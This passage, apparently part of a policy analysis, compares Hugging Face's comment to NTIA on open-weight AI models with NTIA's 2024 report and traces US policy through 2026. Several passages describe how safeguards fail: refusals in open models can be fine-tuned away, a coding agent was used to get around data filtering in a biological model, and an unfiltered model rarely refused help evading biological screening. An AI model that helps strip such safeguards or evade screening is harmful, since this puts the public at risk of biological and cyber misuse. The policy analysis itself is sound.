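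This test was sensible because it measured what a determined attacker could get from the weights. But the result applies to one model, and o3 is now an old baseline. In April 2026, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested early versions of GPT-5.5, a closed model, on expert-level biology questions, and they scored higher than every human expert. Answering questions well doesn't prove that a model could guide a beginner through laboratory work, and SecureBio called its results on practical tasks less conclusive. But the scores do mean that nobody can still rely on the reassuring findings of 2024. Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* reports that leading developers and government testers now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern.

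Open and closed models also differ a lot in what they refuse to do. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 models from ten developers. Their refusal rates on dangerous biology questions ranged from less than 10 percent to almost 100 percent, and no open-weight model came close to the top. Some of this gap reflects the choices of developers, who could train open models to refuse more often. But refusals offer less protection in an open model, because users can often fine-tune them away.

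A developer can add a second layer of protection to a closed model by putting separate filters around it, as SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) illustrates. When OpenAI switched off the filters around an early version of this closed model, the model rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening. With the full set of safeguards in place, it refused them throughout. OpenAI corrected the weakness after SecureBio reported it. If a developer finds such a weakness after publishing a model's weights, it can release a better version but can't make anyone switch to it.

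### Filtering data and removing models

Hugging Face proposes safeguards at several stages of a model's development and release. Before training, developers can remove data that would make misuse easier, as StarCoder 2's developers did with known malware. At release, developers can gate the model and document its limits. Afterwards, the platform can add warnings, restrict access or take the model down.

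Filtering training data has the best evidence for protecting open models, most of it newer than the comment. Tse and colleagues report that models trained on filtered data resist harmful fine-tuning far better than models whose developers add safeguards after training, and that filtering didn't reduce performance on unrelated tasks. The idea is that fine-tuning can easily restore an ability that safeguards only suppress, but not one the model never learned.

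However, researchers don't yet know exactly which training material produces which abilities, and a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it later. *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, describes an AI engineer with no biology experience who used a coding agent to get around data filtering in a biological model. Tse and colleagues recommend combining filtering with other safeguards.

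Gating can be useful as a temporary measure. Z.AI first let selected security partners test its GLM-5.3 model, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations in 2026. This gave the company a chance to find problems while it could still act on them.

Hugging Face said it required documentation for models and datasets with more than 10,000 downloads. A threshold like that would exempt nearly all of the celebrity models on Civitai, which averaged only about 430 downloads each.

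Hugging Face cites GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from the message board 4chan, as an example of moderation after release. It says it acted to limit the use of such models, which produce unusually large amounts of harassing text, and of models that copy a person's voice or likeness without consent. The comment doesn't explain what Hugging Face did about GPT-4chan or how well it worked. Hugging Face compares models built for harm to malware, and argues that a platform can sometimes act more readily than a company that would have to withdraw its own commercial product.

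The point about incentives is fair, but removing a model doesn't delete the copies people already have. Tse and colleagues add that restrictions on an original model don't reliably carry over to altered versions that users upload.

Moderation may still reduce the number of harmful models that are easy to find. In a sample of 5,158 popular image models on Hugging Face, Hawkins and colleagues identified 197 deepfake models, or about 4 percent, compared with 18 percent on Civitai. At the time, Hugging Face's rules banned content depicting people without their consent, while Civitai's didn't clearly ban such models. The sites attract different users and the researchers selected models from them differently, so the rules may explain only part of the gap. Hugging Face also seems to have mostly waited for complaints, since many of the 197 models openly named the person they were made to imitate.

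## What did Hugging Face ask for, and what did NTIA decide?

Hugging Face asked for rules that depend on how people use a model and apply equally to open and closed models. In July 2024 NTIA advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being, which suited Hugging Face, but it also left open the option of using several powers the company hadn't asked for. Less than six months later, President Trump revoked the executive order that had prompted NTIA's work. By late 2026, US policy treated American open-weight models more leniently than closed ones, which neither Hugging Face nor NTIA had proposed.

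### The requests

Hugging Face made its requests throughout its answers on risk, governance and planning. Its main request was that policy should "target use cases and provide guidelines for all models across availability". Under such a policy, a bank that used AI to judge loan applications would have the same duties whether it downloaded the model or used it through an API.

Hugging Face also opposed thresholds based on a single measure, such as the order's 10^26 training operations. It argued that no single variable reliably indicates what a model can do, and that any such threshold would shift with time and incentives.

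For models that do cross a threshold, Hugging Face recommended starting with voluntary reporting. Developers would disclose which replicable evaluations they had run, "rather than red-teaming results". In red-teaming, testers try to make a model misbehave. The order already required some developers to hand over their red-team results, and Hugging Face didn't explain why it wanted something different. Other people can check the results of replicable tests, whereas a red team's findings depend on who is on the team. But a determined attacker behaves more like a red team than like someone running a standard test. When OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible, it was looking for evidence that standard tests can miss.

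Hugging Face asked for transparency requirements on all commercial products and some mandatory disclosure for models that meet a "base level requirement", which it didn't define. It also wanted extra scrutiny, including cybersecurity audits, for models that run on very large amounts of cloud computing. These duties would fall mainly on companies that sell AI services, while a volunteer who uploads weights for free might have none. Treating the two differently is reasonable, because a product with millions of users does more damage when it fails. It also benefits Hugging Face, whose site depends on free uploads.

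Hugging Face wanted one accountable organisation to run all this, with enough money to keep up with the technology. It proposed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. It based the idea on the EU's AI Office, which can decide case by case whether an AI model poses a systemic risk.

Hugging Face's smaller requests included an AI version of the "software bill of materials", a list of the components in a program, so that customers could see which version of which model a product runs on. The company also asked for common disclosure standards across countries and for computing resources for public-interest researchers.

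### NTIA's conclusion

NTIA considered three approaches: restricting open weights, monitoring them while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring, concluding that the evidence was too weak to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It added that a ban would prevent much of the research needed to settle the question.

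NTIA also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. This was awkward because the report recommended monitoring and waiting to act, and the safety of waiting depended on the government's ability to notice problems.

NTIA supported open models more strongly in its publicity than in its report. NTIA (2024) titled its press release "NTIA Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation", and in a fact sheet NTIA (2024) described its recommendations as supporting the wide availability of powerful models' key components. FedScoop's *Commerce report recommends government monitor open AI foundation model risks* described the report more accurately as "ultimately inconclusive".

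### What counts as a marginal risk

NTIA used a stricter definition of marginal risk than most commenters. A risk had to meet three conditions:

- It is greater when a dual-use model's weights are open than when they are closed.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models too small to count as dual-use.
- It comes from future open-weight models, over and above those already released.

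Suppose a developer plans to publish a model that can guide a beginner through writing malware. If closed models give the same help just as readily, making the model open adds no risk. The dual-use model also adds no risk if a search engine or a small model already gives that help. And if people downloaded an equally capable model last year, withholding the new one does little to reduce the risk.

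Under a strict reading of the condition about small models, non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) isn't a marginal risk, because the image models used to make it are too small to count as dual-use. NTIA still discussed NCII at length as a marginal risk and didn't resolve the inconsistency.

Comparing a model with earlier releases is reasonable for a government deciding whether to restrict it, since the government can't withdraw the models already released. NTIA said the comparison mattered most for policies that restrict weights. But the comparison can miss risk that builds up over many releases. NTIA warned against using existing unsafe systems to excuse new ones, though it didn't say how to track the cumulative risk.

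Its appendix contains a partial answer. NTIA sketched an illustrative decision grid for weapons, based on who could make one with a model's help and how easily that person could get the materials. If only someone with a specialised doctorate could do it, with materials from a heavily regulated supplier, the government would do nothing. If an average person could do it with the same materials, the only option in the grid is to restrict both model weights and access to closed models. In other cells, the government could control the materials instead. NTIA didn't recommend these exact thresholds. But the grid is based on the total danger, regardless of which release caused it, so a series of small increases would eventually cross a threshold.

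### Collect, evaluate, act

NTIA's plan had three steps. The government would first collect evidence by supporting research and by encouraging or, where appropriate, requiring audits. Much of this work would involve closed models, because their abilities are a good indication of what open models will soon be able to do. NTIA also wanted criteria for deciding which dual-use models should be tested before their developers publish the weights.

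Officials would then compare the evidence with thresholds set for each risk. They could act if the added risks substantially outweighed the added benefits. NTIA described options ranging from blocking a model's release altogether to allowing access only through a hosted service. It said such limits would burden open development and should require significant evidence. Often a different measure would work better, such as stronger email filters against phishing.

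The two documents compare as follows:

| Issue | The comment | The NTIA report |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on open weights | Requests none; aims rules at uses | None for now, but possible later |
| Open and closed models | Similar general conditions for both | Manage the risks of both, though methods may differ |
| Thresholds | No single measure | Many factors, with training compute as a rough first filter |
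| Reporting and audits | Voluntary reporting first; some mandatory disclosure and audits | Encourage audits and disclosure; compel them if appropriate |
| Outside researchers | Access to models and computing | Access to certain closed models; public research funding |
| Responsible body | One accountable organisation, preferably NIST | Several agencies, with model testing at NIST |
| Hosting platforms | Describes Hugging Face's own rules | Government could make platforms block restricted weights |

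Hugging Face and NTIA agreed closely on thresholds, but NTIA gave better evidence. NTIA noted that Meta's Llama 3 8B beat the older Llama 2 70B on a number of tests, although only the older model was large enough to meet the order's definition. NTIA listed ten factors to consider, including training data, the number of users and measured abilities.

NTIA also saw that falling costs complicate the choice of threshold. It cited a rule of thumb that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls by three quarters each year. At that rate, a $100 million model would cost about $1.6 million to match after three years. Falling costs could justify stricter thresholds, because smaller models become more capable, or looser ones, because nobody can enforce a rule against thousands of developers.

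Hugging Face and NTIA differed most on platforms. When NTIA asked about the role of hosting services, Hugging Face described its own access controls, documentation rules and content policy. It didn't say whether platforms should refuse models that fail safety standards, or who should set those standards. NTIA suggested that the government could require platforms to keep restricted weights off their sites, which would give Hugging Face a legal duty it had neither offered to accept nor argued against.

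### Eight endnotes

NTIA cited the comment in eight of its 286 endnotes:

| Endnote | What NTIA cited the comment for |
|---|---|
| 21 | How people share weights |
| 32 | The difficulty of estimating when open models catch up |
| 152 | Openness as a help in finding bias |
| 164 | Weights as only one part of openness |
| 181 | Open models that run on ordinary hardware |
| 192 | The need to share models so others can check research |
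| 216 | The similarity between open-weight risks and other software risks |
| 254 | Innovation and research as the main benefits of openness |

NTIA's staff clearly read Hugging Face's comment and found it useful, but they cited it mostly for background and for the benefits of openness, and never in the notes to their recommendations. Endnote 30 quotes or cites 17 comments in support of marginal-risk analysis. Hugging Face's isn't among them, even though the company made the same kind of comparison.

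A citation also doesn't show that a comment changed anyone's mind. Google, Intel, the Future of Life Institute and several others told NTIA that openness is a matter of degree, but NTIA had already taken that view in its request for comment. With so many commenters making the same points, NTIA could have written much the same report without Hugging Face.

Hugging Face's less common requests included replicable evaluations in place of red-team results and a bill of materials for AI systems. Neither appears in NTIA's recommendations. If NTIA had adopted an idea that few others proposed, that would be stronger evidence of Hugging Face's influence. Solaiman's earlier paper on degrees of release may have mattered more than the comment, since NTIA cited the paper in both its request for comment and its report.

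### The policymaking runway

NTIA's plan depends on having time to act between a leading closed model gaining an ability and open-weight models matching it, a period NTIA called the "policymaking runway." During that period, officials can study the ability while a company still controls access to it. Once open-weight models have the ability, officials may never be able to remove it from circulation.

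NTIA had asked commenters to estimate how long open models take to match closed ones. Hugging Face declined, writing that "timelines vary" with a model's usefulness and cost. It said open developers benefit from more efficient methods, while closed developers have more data and money. It also said that responsible attempts to reproduce a closed model take longer because their developers deal with legal and ethical problems in advance. Meta and the open research group EleutherAI also declined to give a general figure.

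Others did, and NTIA collected their answers:

| Commenter | Estimated lag in early 2024 |
|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy | About 18 months |
| Unlearn.AI | 6 to 12 months behind OpenAI's models |
| Stability AI | 8 to 10 months for GPT-3.5, down from about 28 for GPT-2 |

Stability AI's claim that the gap between open and closed models was closing relies on a poor example. It treated GPT-2 as a closed model that open developers took 28 months to approach, but OpenAI had published GPT-2's weights. The other figures depend on which models and tests each commenter chose, so they show a rough range at best.

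The lag later seems to have shortened. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. NTIA's consultation alone took five months, from its request in late February 2024 to its report on 30 July. With a three-month lag, open models would match the best models available at the start of such a consultation before it ended.

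For NTIA's purposes, the lag in each dangerous ability matters more than the average lag, because open models may catch up quickly in mathematics but slowly in hacking. In July 2026, Kimi K3 still trailed the leading models in hacking.

### After the report

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. This ended the order's reporting requirement for developers of the most powerful models. NTIA had described that requirement as a significant step towards collecting better evidence. The NTIA report was only advice, so the new administration did not need to repeal it.

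Some of the monitoring survived. NTIA had counted on NIST's AI Safety Institute to test leading models. The new administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. CAISI has since tested Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek's and Kimi K3, against American ones. Those comparisons help measure the runway, but they fall well short of the standing list of risks, thresholds and prepared responses that NTIA recommended.

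In March 2025 Hugging Face sent the White House suggestions for a new national AI plan, calling for support for open science, more efficient and reliable models, and security through transparent systems. The resulting plan, *America's AI Action Plan*, came out in July 2025 and encouraged open-weight models. It said they help start-ups avoid dependence on one provider, let organisations keep sensitive data to themselves, and make rigorous academic research possible. Hugging Face had made all three arguments to NTIA, but so had many others. The plan left the decision to publish weights to developers and said the government should create a supportive environment for open models.

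Policy on closed models then became stricter. In June 2026 Trump signed an order on testing powerful models before release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that the order allows the government access to certain models in the 30 days before release. Officials described the detailed framework to AI companies on 4 August. Ramkumar's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities and exempts American open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption. The tests are voluntary, but executives told the Journal that skipping them would be risky.

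The exemption is more generous to open developers than what Hugging Face requested in 2024, when it asked for similar conditions for widely sold and widely shared models. It also departs from NTIA's advice to test some models before their weights become public. Testing closed models first makes sense as long as they stay ahead, because officials can learn what open models will do next. But if an American company published a model as capable as the best closed ones, the framework would exempt it even though an open release, unlike a closed one, can't be reversed. Xinhua reported that exempt models might face review later if their abilities jump, but that would be too late for a model already on the internet.

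The details remain uncertain because the White House hadn't published the framework by mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a "de facto" licensing system and noted that even its coverage was unclear. Official enthusiasm for open models also has limits. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, noted that open-weight AI wasn't among the 15 technologies the White House listed in August as critical to national security.

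Restrictions are still under discussion. NTIA named export law as one possible legal basis for limiting weights, but warned that courts might treat some limits as restrictions on speech. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, 2026) questions whether a government could implement a ban at all.

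Industry groups are lobbying against limits on open models. The Business Software Alliance told NTIA in 2024 that any specific policy on these models should wait until people understood their marginal risk better. In December 2026 it was urging lawmakers to preserve access to them, and one of its main arguments was that they lower the cost of AI (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).
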